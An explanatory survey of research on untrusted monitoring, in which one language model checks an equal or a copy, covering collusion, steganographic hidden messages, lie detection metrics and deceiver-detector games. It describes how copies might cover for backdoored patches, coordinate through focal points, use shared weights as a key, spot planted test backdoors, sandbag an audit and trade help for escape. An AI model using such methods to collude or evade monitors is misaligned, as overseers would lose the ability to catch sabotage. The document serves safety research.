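# Collusion and lie detection between language models of equal capability

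## How one model comes to check its equal

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write software, handle email and run commands on other computers. No person reads much of this work line by line, but it still has to be checked, and increasingly another language model does the checking. Research on collusion and lie detection between models of equal capability examines what happens when the checker is no more capable than the model it checks. The checker is often a copy of that model.

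Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and changing files, to fix a fault in its payment software. The agent writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Before applying the patch, the company starts a second instance of the same model (a separate run, with no memory of the first), shows it the patch and asks whether it is safe. If the second instance answers yes, the company applies the patch. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes similar existing practices, in which coding agents review code they have written and assistants with access to tools decide whether the actions they propose are safe to carry out.

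The actor, which many papers call the policy, is the model that does the work. The monitor is the model that reads the work and judges whether it is honest or safe. Untrusted monitoring means using a monitor that might have aims its developers did not intend, usually another instance of the actor. The idea goes back to December 2023, when Shlegeris (2023) announced *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024), a paper that used an untrusted model as a monitor.

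People have more reason to trust a weaker model to behave well as a monitor, but it may not understand the work. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sufficiently capable actor can act in ways that a weak monitor cannot evaluate. In the payment example, a weaker model might find each line of the patch plausible and miss what the lines do together. A second copy of the actor should be able to follow most of what the actor can write, but nobody can vouch for its behaviour. It runs on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves, so it presumably has whatever aims training gave the actor. If the actor put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the patch on purpose, the monitor may have the same reason to let it through.

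### Four reasons for a wrong approval

If the patch contains a backdoor and the monitor approves it, the monitor may simply have failed to recognise the backdoor. Such honest misses are common on hard material. Rivera and colleagues showed two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, advice from an AI that steered safety research towards the worse option, and asked whether the advice was sabotage. Neither model had yet been trained to cover for anyone, but they still approved 71 to 79% of the sabotaged items. Rivera and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the items.

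A monitor can also be lenient unintentionally. Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presents it in a fresh one. They call this self-attribution bias and think it unlikely to have the same causes as collusion between scheming models, but it also gives bad actions better ratings than they should get. A second instance that starts from a blank conversation, as in the payment example, avoids this bias. It may still give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, a tendency called self-preference, which Khullar and colleagues distinguish from self-attribution bias.

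In deliberate cover, the monitor recognises the backdoor but reports the patch as acceptable. This is collusion in the narrow sense that Rivera and colleagues use, and they point out that it needs no signal from the actor. Two copies with the same disposition can behave as partners even if only the patch passes between them.

In a broader sense, collusion is any cooperation between models against their overseer's intention, including coordination by hidden message. The actor can use steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that only the monitor picks it up. Such a message would be useful even between copies with the same aims, because a monitor that finds a backdoor cannot easily determine whether another copy put it there or the developers planted it as a test.

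All of these look the same from outside because in each case a bad patch went in with the monitor's approval. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the monitor recognised and what would have changed its verdict.

To judge whether a monitor recognized sabotage, researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Rivera and colleagues count the approval of sabotage as collusion only if the reasoning identifies the sabotage. In one of their transcripts, a monitor they had trained to collude writes that the recommendation is sabotage and that it will cover for it, then reports no sabotage. This is about as clear as evidence of recognition gets, at least for a model trained this way. A chain of thought that never mentions the sabotage is much weaker evidence that the monitor honestly missed it, because, as Rivera and colleagues concede, a monitor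 could stop expressing recognition and continue to approve sabotage.

Another approach is to give the same items to a monitor of similar ability that has no reason to cover for the actor. If it misses just as many, difficulty explains the misses. Rivera and colleagues tested the original versions of their two models, which missed 18% and 25% of the misbehaving items, while the versions trained to collude approved 91 to 92% of the same items. So perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the colluding models' wrong approvals might have happened without that training.

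Khullar and colleagues keep the action fixed and change only who appears to have produced it. If the monitor's verdict changes with the apparent author, it is hard to explain as an honest miss, because the fault is equally visible in both cases. The monitor could still be either lenient or covering for the other model, since covering can also depend on authorship. Rivera and colleagues trained their monitors to pass wrong answers to anatomy questions when the prompt attributes them to an AI, and to flag wrong answers when it attributes them to a human. The authorship test therefore also needs evidence that the monitor recognized the fault.

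The natural check for hidden messages is to reword the actor's text before the monitor sees it, and Rivera and colleagues mention paraphrasing among the defences proposed in earlier work. A thorough rewording should remove a message hidden in the wording, but it leaves a backdoor in the code's logic intact. If the monitor approves less often after the rewording, something in the wording was helping, but it need not have been a message, because rewording also removes the familiar style on which self-preference may depend. Having another copy of the actor do the rewording would keep the style, but it would require trusting a third copy.

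### Lies, and how to score a detector

An actor that hides a backdoor in a patch lies when it describes the patch as only a bug fix, since the backdoor itself is not a statement. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests lie detectors by turning such hidden acts into statements that are either true or false. After each step an agent takes, the test adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, and a reply that denies it.

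A lie, unlike a mistake, is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models in 1,500 situations that pressure them to misstate a fact. It gives separate scores for honesty, which compares what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy, which compares what it believes with the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

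Definitions of lying differ slightly. Ren and colleagues also require that the model intend the listener to accept the statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues leave out intention and count any statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. All of the definitions need some way to establish what the model believes. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody presses it to say otherwise, though whether that amounts to belief is a hard question.

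Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which a monitor that reads only text may be unable to determine. Hollinsworth and colleagues worked with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it. Both give the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one has the goal and is therefore lying. A monitor that sees only the denial has no way to judge both models correctly, however capable it is.

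Scoring a monitor is mostly counting when the truth is known. Many monitors give a suspicion score rather than a verdict, and the developer picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. The example below uses ten imaginary statements, two of them lies, and a threshold of 50.

| Item | What it is | Suspicion score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lie | 90 | Flag |
| 2 | Honest | 60 | Flag |
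| 3 | Lie | 40 | Pass |
| 4 | Honest | 35 | Pass |
| 5 | Honest | 30 | Pass |
| 6 | Honest | 25 | Pass |
| 7 | Honest | 20 | Pass |
| 8 | Honest | 15 | Pass |
| 9 | Honest | 10 | Pass |
| 10 | Honest | 5 | Pass |

The share caught is the share of lies that the monitor flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest items that it flags, here one of eight, or 12.5%. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because this monitor would score eight out of ten, the same as a monitor that passed everything.

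Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest items cleared. The documentation page *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*, from the software library scikit-learn, defines it as "the average of recall obtained on each class". For the table, it is (0.5 + 0.875) / 2, or about 0.69. The monitor that passes everything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

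AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest item, and 0.5 is again chance. Two lies and eight honest items make 16 pairs. The monitor orders 15 of them correctly and gets only the pair of items 2 and 3 wrong, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

On these ten items, the monitor has a balanced accuracy of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.94, and the difference comes entirely from the threshold. With a threshold of 38 instead of 50, it would have caught both lies with no further false alarm, and its balanced accuracy would also have been 0.94. A high AUROC means that some threshold would do well on those items, but the developer still has to find it in advance. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test monitors on other models' work may choose the wrong threshold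 for monitors that will judge their own work.

The share of a monitor's reports that are real also depends on how rare bad patches are. If 10 patches in 1,000 were bad, a monitor with the table's rates would catch 5 of them and raise about 124 false alarms, so roughly one report in 26 would be real.

### What copies can stand in for

These pairings matter beyond code review. If AI systems come to do work that people cannot follow, the only checkers able to follow it may be systems of about the same ability. It would then matter a great deal whether a deceiver or a detector has the advantage when the two are equally capable. Researchers can study this on a small scale with two instances of a current model. General ability is hard to measure, but two copies of the same model are equal by construction.

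Copies of a model share weights, and perhaps aims, while rivals from two different developers share neither. A copy may therefore have a motive to cover for its twin that a rival would lack. It may also have the same blind spots, or a better idea of where to look for faults. So results from copies could make rivals seem either better or worse at checking each other than they are. If a copy approves bad work, that does not show that equals in general would do so. If a rival flags the work, that is little evidence about collusion, since the rival may have had no reason to collude.

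Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so they collected lies using games of deception, instructions and pressure to lie, and conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly. Incidents in 2026 have begun to provide cases that researchers did not elicit, but most of the experimental evidence still rests on deception that was prompted or trained in. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such material represents the kind that worries people most. They call this kind strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring something about. A poker player who bluffs does this, while an opossum that plays dead probably does not, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice seems to them more like the opossum.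 A model that lies because its prompt casts it as a liar may only be playing a part. The same concern applies to collusion, where Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours they installed may be shallower than ones that arise naturally.

Equal general ability does not guarantee equal skill at lying and at detecting lies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as a deceiver and one as a detector. Both ratings could rise with general ability, but at different rates, and which rose faster depended on the task. Detection gained more in Mafia, a party game in which players look for a hidden culprit. Attackers gained more in a game about backdoors in code, though mainly because more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Two copies of a model that are evenly matched at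 one level of ability could therefore be unevenly matched at the next, and which side has the advantage would depend on the kind of work the monitor has to check.

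## What theory says about collusion between equals and its detection

When one copy of a model monitors another, the two may be equally good at hiding backdoors and at finding them, but the monitor's skill gives no protection if it approves the backdoors it finds. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when a monitor would approve a backdoor and when the monitored copy would count on that approval. The theory treats both models as having preferences, which need only mean that each picks some outcomes over others fairly reliably, though even that is an assumption.

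Collusion without communication requires the monitor to recognise the misbehaviour and prefer concealing it to reporting it. The actor must also expect the monitor to conceal it. Otherwise, only a reckless actor would take the risk, and if the monitor did cover for it, that would be luck rather than cooperation.

### One actor and one monitor

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a backdoor is worth 3 to the actor if the monitor covers for it and −2 if the monitor reports it, while a clean patch is worth 0. If the actor thinks the monitor will cover for it with probability p, a backdoor is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.4. In general, with a gain of G and a loss of L, the actor misbehaves when p is above L / (G + L). So a developer can discourage misbehaviour by increasing the actor's loss from being reported. If that loss were 12 instead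 of 2, the actor would need to be more than 80% confident of cover.

The developer can also change the monitor's payoffs, for example by giving it 1 for reporting a real backdoor and 0 for covering. The monitor will then report every backdoor it recognises, and an actor that knows this will write a clean patch. This removes the collusive outcome, although the actor would still plant a backdoor if it expected the monitor not to report it.

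All of this assumes that the monitor recognises the backdoor. The actor gets a payoff of 3 whether the monitor knowingly approves the backdoor or fails to notice it, so the threshold of 0.4 applies to the combined probability of both. Against an honest monitor that misses a quarter of backdoors, the actor loses 0.75 on average by planting one. If the monitor misses three quarters, close to the rate Rivera and colleagues found for sabotaged research advice, the actor gains 1.75. Rewarding reports doesn't reduce these misses unless it also makes the monitor better at detecting backdoors.

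The reward also has to depend on whether the report is true, since a monitor that received 1 for every report would do best by reporting every patch. Someone then has to find out which reports are true. This is difficult because patches are hard to evaluate, which is why the developer wanted a capable monitor.

Whether a copy would cover for the actor depends on the copy's exact objective. The table compares three monitors, each of which would receive a payoff of 1 for a true report.

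| Monitor | Payoff if it covers | Payoff if it reports | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with no interest in the backdoor | 0 | 1 | Report |
| Copy that wants the backdoor in place as much as the actor does | 3 | −1 | Cover |
| Copy that wants only its own reward | 0 | 1 | Report |

The copy in the second row loses 2 when the backdoor fails and gets a reward of 1 for reporting. Reporting would be the better choice for this copy only if the reward exceeded 5. The copy in the third row has the same goal as its twin only in the sense that each copy's goal is its own reward.

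Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Some models might care only about reward on the current episode, roughly the stretch of work that training scores. Others, which he calls schemers, would perform well in training so that they or other AIs could gain power later. Two schemers with the same weights could easily be in the situation described in the second row. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a model that performs well in substantial part for this reason, given that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. This is one person's judgement, but the argument for expecting copies to cover for each other depends a good deal on it, because sharing weights is not enough if the weights encode a purely selfish aim.

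A rival has no such reason to cover for the actor, but the actor might offer it one. Carlsmith considers deals between AIs with different values, such as one in which GPT-6 inserts a backdoor that will later let GPT-8 escape, in the hope that GPT-8 will share the power it gains. But once GPT-8 had that power, it could simply keep it. He discusses two solutions that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested. The AIs might inspect each other's code for a binding commitment, or the first AI might predict the second so well that it helps only if the second will in fact reciprocate. Inspection would require one model to write a commitment into its own weights and another to verify it, probably using methods that people do not know about. Carlsmith finds these assumptions quite strong for systems only somewhat beyond human ability.

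Copies that want the same outcome need none of this, because the backdoor's success is itself the reward. The actor can also guess what its copy will do simply by considering what it would do in the monitor's position. That guess could still be wrong, because the two instances have different instructions, and a model that is writing code may be a poor judge of what it would do when asked to look for sabotage.

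Even a copy with exactly the actor's aims may have reason to report a backdoor, because developers can plant backdoors as tests. Suppose that covering for a planted backdoor is worth −6 to the monitor, because the developers then retrain it, and that reporting one is worth 0. If a share t of the backdoors it sees are planted, covering is worth 3(1 − t) − 6t on average and reporting is worth −2(1 − t). Reporting is better once t exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. Developers should be able to reach that share easily if real sabotage is rare, but the planted backdoors have to be convincing. If the monitor could tell which backdoors were real, it would again have an incentive to cover for those.

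### Adding more monitors

With several monitors, the patch gets through only if all of them cover for the actor. Suppose each monitor covers with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the actor attempts a backdoor only if the chance that all of them cover is above 0.4. One monitor will not deter this actor. With eight monitors the chance is 0.43, which is still above the threshold, but with nine it falls to 0.39 and the actor is deterred.

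In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) used considerations of this kind to argue that developers can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems. He was replying to people who assumed that such systems would inevitably band together against their overseers, making it pointless to have one check another. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the argument and lists the relevant conditions. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that can communicate freely, interact repeatedly and all know that they are in this position, and when a partial conspiracy is enough. It is harder among many different systems that communicate little and make one-off decisions, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems of the second kind. For instance, competing proposals and independent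 critics tend to improve answers, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier questions gives more stable results.

One objection is that nine copies are not nine independent monitors. If the 0.9 describes uncertainty about a disposition that all nine share, then either all of them cover up the backdoor or none does, and the chance that it gets through is still 0.9. Because they share weights, the copies may have the same aims, so none needs persuading, and the same habits of interpretation, so none needs the plan explained. Similarly, among the less standard reasons why a model might scheme, Carlsmith worries most that AIs might have similar motivations by default and that they might coordinate.

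This is a good objection to using copies, but it doesn't refute most of Drexler's argument. He claims that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, and he lists similarity among the things to avoid. Using a single copy to check the actor has two features on that list, because there are only two systems and they are as alike as possible. In other respects the setup does fairly well, since the monitor decides once, sees little except the patch, and can expose the backdoor with a single report.

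So a lot depends on whether developers can find monitors that are as capable as the actor but different from it in the ways that matter. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, perhaps by similar methods, and nobody knows how independent their dispositions are. Two such models would presumably fall somewhere between the independent monitors and the nine copies in the example.

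### Focal points

With more than one monitor, the payoffs may not determine the outcome. Suppose two monitors read the same patch, and each gets 2 if both cover, 0 if it reports, and −3 if it covers while the other reports, since the developers then learn that it kept quiet. Both covering and both reporting are equilibria, meaning that neither monitor would gain by changing its choice alone. Each monitor should cover only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will.

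People often solve such problems with a focal point, an option they each pick because it stands out to all of them. If two people have to name the same number from 683, 1,000, 417 and 926 without talking to each other, both will probably say 1,000. Any of the other numbers would work just as well if both chose it, but each person can expect the other to notice 1,000. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, also called Schelling points, in 1960.

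Copies of a model look well suited to coordinating through focal points, since whatever stands out to one should stand out to another, and experiments have begun to measure how often they coordinate. But a focal point can also work against collusion. If monitors are prompted to report anything suspicious and were rewarded for such reports thousands of times in training, reporting may be the option that stands out. Focal points also cannot create a motive to collude. They help monitors that would each cover up suspicious behavior if the other did, but they don't affect a monitor that prefers to report regardless.

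*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses focal points to question a standard idea in computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let a program process confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Even a program that can only send its owner a bill might hide information in the exact amount. When such a channel can't be closed, Lampson advised reducing its capacity, the amount of information that can pass through it.

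Schroeder de Witt objects that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because a small leak can still do great harm if sender and receiver both understand what would be worth leaking. If a customer's record holds a million bits and the channel carries one, a program with no strategy might leak an arbitrary bit, which would usually be worthless, but a strategic program could use the bit to signal whether the customer is about to default on a loan. The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, but if one question is obviously the most important, the two sides can settle on it without communicating.

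A narrow channel still prevents most of the harm if that harm is spread over many bits. It also works if the sender is not strategic, or if the two sides have too little in common to settle on the same question. Copies of a model seem likely to have enough in common.

Something similar applies to the monitor that cannot tell planted backdoors from real ones. It already has the patch, so it needs only one more bit to tell them apart, and both copies can probably work out what that bit should convey. Schroeder de Witt argues that tests in which an overseer poses as a collaborator stop working once agents can authenticate their messages (prove to each other who sent them), because the overseer can no longer imitate a real partner. Planted backdoors are tests of this kind, in which the developers pose as the collaborator.

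Schroeder de Witt expects colluding agents to gain more than their monitors as models improve, because capability helps an overseer mainly to watch and narrow channels, while it helps the agents use whatever channel remains. This seems plausible but far from established. The note is a conceptual argument without experiments, and the studies it cites on whether models converge on the same conventions do not test its central claim about harm. Schroeder de Witt recommends relying less on narrowing channels and more on incentives and on controlling what the agents have in common. The advice about incentives fits the earlier game, where a monitor that prefers to report has no use for a signal.

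### Messages that look innocent

The actor could try to send its signal in the description that accompanies the patch. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detecting such messages as a statistical test. A reader receives a text and has to decide whether it contains a hidden message. Innocent writers produce each possible text with some probability, and so do writers who hide messages. The reader can use only the differences between these two distributions to decide.

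Cachin measures the difference by relative entropy, which is the average over innocent texts of the logarithm of a ratio: a text's probability among innocent texts divided by its probability among texts with hidden messages. Relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the scheme is perfectly secure. Under such a scheme, if innocent authors thank the reader in 30% of their descriptions, authors hiding messages also do so in 30%, and the same is true of every other feature and combination of features.

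Therefore, nobody who reads only the messages can beat chance, however intelligent they are. Any rule the reader uses flags some share of innocent texts, say 20%. Because texts with hidden messages have the same distribution, the rule flags 20% of those too. Its balanced accuracy is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, and any other share gives the same result.

Schemes that fall slightly short of perfect security are still hard to catch from one text. If the relative entropy is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), Pinsker's inequality implies that the share caught can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points, which limits balanced accuracy to 0.55. But relative entropy adds up across independent messages, so over 100 of them it reaches 2, and the inequality no longer rules out near-certain detection. With perfect security, the relative entropy stays at zero however many messages the reader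 collects.

The intended receiver must still be able to read what others cannot. Designers of such schemes usually assume that an opponent knows the method, so the receiver needs some other advantage, normally a secret key. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes a setting in which the sender and receiver share a private key over a secure channel before they start.

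Strictly speaking, the key is needed to protect the content of the message. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for a large class of sources of innocent text, a scheme can be perfectly secure even if the two parties share no secret, provided the hidden message already looks like random noise. If the message were plain English, a reader who knew the method could decode every text and see which results made sense. Encryption prevents this, but it requires a key. *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009) makes the usual assumption that the sender has encrypted the message with a key shared only with the receiver.

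Schroeder de Witt points to partial exceptions, newer schemes that let two parties without a shared secret establish one over the open channel, provided their messages contain enough randomness. The guarantee is weaker than Cachin's because it holds only against readers with limited computing power. Every real reader fits that description, so the weaker guarantee may be all that colluding models would need. Experiments are needed to show whether current models could use such schemes reliably, without help and without anyone noticing the effort.

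### Shared weights as a secret

Two copies of a model share the same weights, which most outsiders lack. The copies might use the weights as a secret against a reader without access to them, if both could derive the same key. But in untrusted monitoring the developer also has the weights and can run a third copy. If the third copy starts from the same prompt, it can work out whatever the first two can work out from the weights alone. The weights are therefore a poor secret against the developer, or against any monitor that runs on them.

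However, if the third copy shares the aims of the first two, it may report that the description contains nothing unusual even when it has detected something. The developer then has the original problem again, with one more copy involved.

A secret that the first two copies share and the third lacks would have to come from outside the weights, such as from an earlier conversation or a file that only those two have read. Developers can limit such secrets by starting the monitor from a blank conversation and restricting what it receives from the actor. The two could still establish a secret as they go, but that requires messages in both directions, and a monitor that reads one patch and returns one verdict has little opportunity to reply.

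### The steganographic gap

Cachin's definition assumes that somebody knows what innocent text looks like, but nobody knows this for the reasoning of language models. Normal reasoning differs between models, and collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which examples contain hidden messages. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore look at what a message allows its readers to do. A hidden message presumably has a purpose, so it should help a reader who can decode it more than one who cannot.

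Their method compares two readers. The receiver is the model that may know how to decode the message. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know. An auditor picks a task with known answers and measures how well each reader does with the message and without it. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

gap = (receiver with message − receiver without) − (sentinel with message − sentinel without)

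In the full definition, each term is the best performance the reader could achieve on whatever measure the auditor chooses. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if both readers gain equally and 1 if only the receiver gains.

In an invented example, each of 100 patches has a backdoor in one of two files. The task is to identify the file with the backdoor. The message is the actor's description of the patch, and it appears to contain no information about which file that is.

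| Reader | Accuracy without the description | Accuracy with it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 56% | 6 points |

The gap is 24 points and the normalised gap is 24/30, or 0.8, which means the sentinel misses four fifths of what the receiver gains from the description. If the description had openly named the file, the receiver and the sentinel would have improved by about the same amount, and the gap would have been near zero.

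Because the gap depends on behaviour, it can reveal a message that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. It also depends on how useful the hidden information is to the task. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides the task, but a message with no bearing on the task produces none, however long it is. This partly answers Schroeder de Witt, who also co-wrote the work on the gap. He notes that looking at effects helps only if they appear in time to prevent the harm.

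### Experiments with the gap

Current models have only a limited ability to hide messages, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the hiding. In most of their tests, one model was both sender and receiver, and the message was its own reasoning about a problem. They first had the open model Qwen2.5-14B reason in writing about mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel, a second instance of the same model, saw a copy with words scrambled. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with every word scrambled. Because the experimenters created the difference themselves, this result mostly confirms that the measure works as expected.

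Another test used three versions of a model trained on the coin puzzle. One reasoned in plain language, another used a small private vocabulary and the third used a larger one. When the receiver and the sentinel were the same version, the gap was about zero. When the receiver was the version with the largest vocabulary and the sentinel was the plain-language version, the gap was 0.92.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
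|---|---|---|
| Larger vocabulary | Plain language | 0.92 |
| Small vocabulary | Plain language | 0.70 |
| Larger vocabulary | Small vocabulary | 0.29 |
| Any version | Same version | About 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the sentinel encountered two words it had not learned, yet the gaps differ greatly. Learning one private vocabulary apparently made it easier for a sentinel to follow another. Counting unfamiliar words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much a sentinel understands.

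For a third test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor. The auditor had to recover the secret input that activates the backdoor. As the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, the gap grew for every sentinel they tried. Oddly, it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's ciphers, though stricter safeguards in the newer model could also explain the result. If the first explanation is right, the result would be some evidence that related models share conventions that a stronger model from outside the family lacks, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single comparison.

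The gap also depends on the auditor's question. Anwar and colleagues garbled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers intact. The sentinel could still use this reasoning to solve mathematics problems, so the gap for that task was near zero, and an auditor who asked only about the mathematics would have found nothing wrong. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks that showed the model knew it was being tested.

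In another test, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a style that revealed the decision. An untrained copy could read the style just as well, with both about 88% accurate, so there was no positive gap. Under this definition, a signal that any capable model can read is not steganography. A person reading the summary could still miss it, so a gap of zero between two models does not guarantee that people know what the models are communicating.

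A stronger sentinel narrows the gap. When Anwar and colleagues made the sentinel reason for longer about the coin puzzle, it decoded the private vocabulary more often. They also nearly eliminated the gap by training a small model to reword the reasoning so that the sentinel could use it and the receiver's answers stayed the same. This suggests the measure has a use beyond detection, although this training needs access to a receiver that performs honestly.

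That requirement is a weakness of the approach, because the receiver is the model under suspicion and could hide a gap by deliberately doing badly on the auditor's task. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult without knowing which sentinel the auditor will use, because the receiver would have to do badly by just the right amount. The auditor must also be able to intercept the message, replay it to both readers and test their responses safely. The test may miss a message that the receiver acts on only much later. A gap also does not establish intent, because a sentinel may gain less from a text simply because it is less capable.

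Choosing a sentinel is especially hard when the suspects are copies of the same model. A third copy matches the receiver's ability exactly, but it also shares any convention stored in the weights, so the gap would be about zero even if the other two were exchanging messages. It would be useful only if the messages relied on a secret from the other two's context. A model from another developer lacks those weights, but it may be more or less capable, or worse at following the actor's style, and either difference can change the gap without any hidden message. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability. If even the most capable ones gain much less from the message than the receiver does, hidden content becomes a more likely explanation than a difference in ability. Experiments on hidden messages between models make much the same comparison when they test whether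 a partner can read something that an outsider cannot.

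## Games between a deceiver and a detector of equal ability

A monitor that would report any deception it recognised can still miss deception by an equally capable model. To measure how often this happens, researchers have models play games in which one side wins by deceiving and the other by detecting the deception. These games estimate how well a detector performs when it is trying to win. They provide little evidence about collusion, because neither side gains by helping the other.

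Engels and colleagues made the main attempt to study such games across a range of ability. They had 14 models, from the small open model Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o, each play as deceiver and as detector against the others and against a copy of itself. A full grid has 196 pairings, 14 of which pair a model with itself.

### Two ratings for each model

Each model's two Elo ratings, one for each role, predict the result of any pairing:

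chance that the detector wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − detector's rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the detector wins 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, of its games. If the detector leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56 and the detector wins 1 / 1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. A detector that trails by 100 points wins 36%.

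Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the whole grid at once. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A model's detector and deceiver ratings come from the same fit, so they can be compared. If a model is rated 1,300 as a detector and 1,200 as a deceiver, the formula predicts that it will win 64% of its games as the detector against a copy of itself.

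The formula predicts how two copies of a model will do against each other from the model's results against all opponents. One rating per role can't represent anything specific to that pairing, such as blind spots the copies might share. If the win rate between copies is only 50% where the formula predicts 64%, the fit treats most of the difference as noise. The ratings are therefore better evidence about equally capable models in general than about copies of the same model.

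Engels and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena scores to measure each model's general ability. On Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The 14 models scored from 1,103 to 1,377 points. Plotting each role's ratings against these scores gives one line for detectors and one for deceivers.

The heights of the lines at a given score show which side has the advantage between equals of that ability, and the slopes show how that advantage changes as ability increases. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to a model's rating as a detector and 0.6 to its rating as a deceiver. If the sides were evenly matched at 1,100, the detector would lead by 100 rating points at 1,350 and win 64% of games between equals.

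Engels and colleagues expect the lines to bend eventually. They propose that a rating is flat while models are too weak to play at all, rises with general ability, and levels off when play cannot improve any further. They tested this on a counting game without deception, in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the ratings for both roles showed all three stages.

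In the last stage, the first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. One of two perfect players therefore wins every game, even though they are equally able. Deception could work in a similar way. What the detector sees, or how many attempts the deceiver has, might decide most games between equals, so there is no general reason to expect each side to win half of them.

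### Results in three games

Engels and colleagues then studied games about oversight. The table shows how ratings changed with general ability in three of them. In a fourth, a role-play about an AI system escaping control, detection ratings also rose more than deception ratings.

| Game | Detector's task | Detectors' ratings | Deceivers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for one culprit | Rose faster | Rose |
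| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Rose | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a planted fault | Rose | Rose faster |

In Mafia, one player is secretly the culprit and the other five are villagers. Each night the culprit removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the culprit, and the culprit wins once only one villager is left. One model played all five villagers, so when a model faced itself, all six players were copies of that model.

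The villagers' win rates ranged from 20% or less to 100%, depending on the pairing. Detection improved more with general ability than deception did, so games between equally capable models shifted in the villagers' favour as capability increased. If these trends continued, the villagers would eventually have a large advantage.

A 50% win rate for the villagers would be less impressive than it sounds, because they would win many games even if every vote removed a player at random. With random votes, a game that opened with a night would have five players at the first vote and three at the second, so the villagers would win with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or about 47%. If the game opened with a day, they would win 37.5% of the time. Villagers who won half their games would therefore have learned only a little from the discussion, or the culprit would have undone most of what they learned.

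In one game, Gemini 2.0 Flash played every role. A villager tried to identify the culprit by imagining what it would do in the culprit's place, and decided that it would be doing "exactly what I'm doing now". Knowing how a copy thinks lets a model predict the copy's behaviour, but this may not help much, because it exposes a guilty copy only if guilt changes that behaviour.

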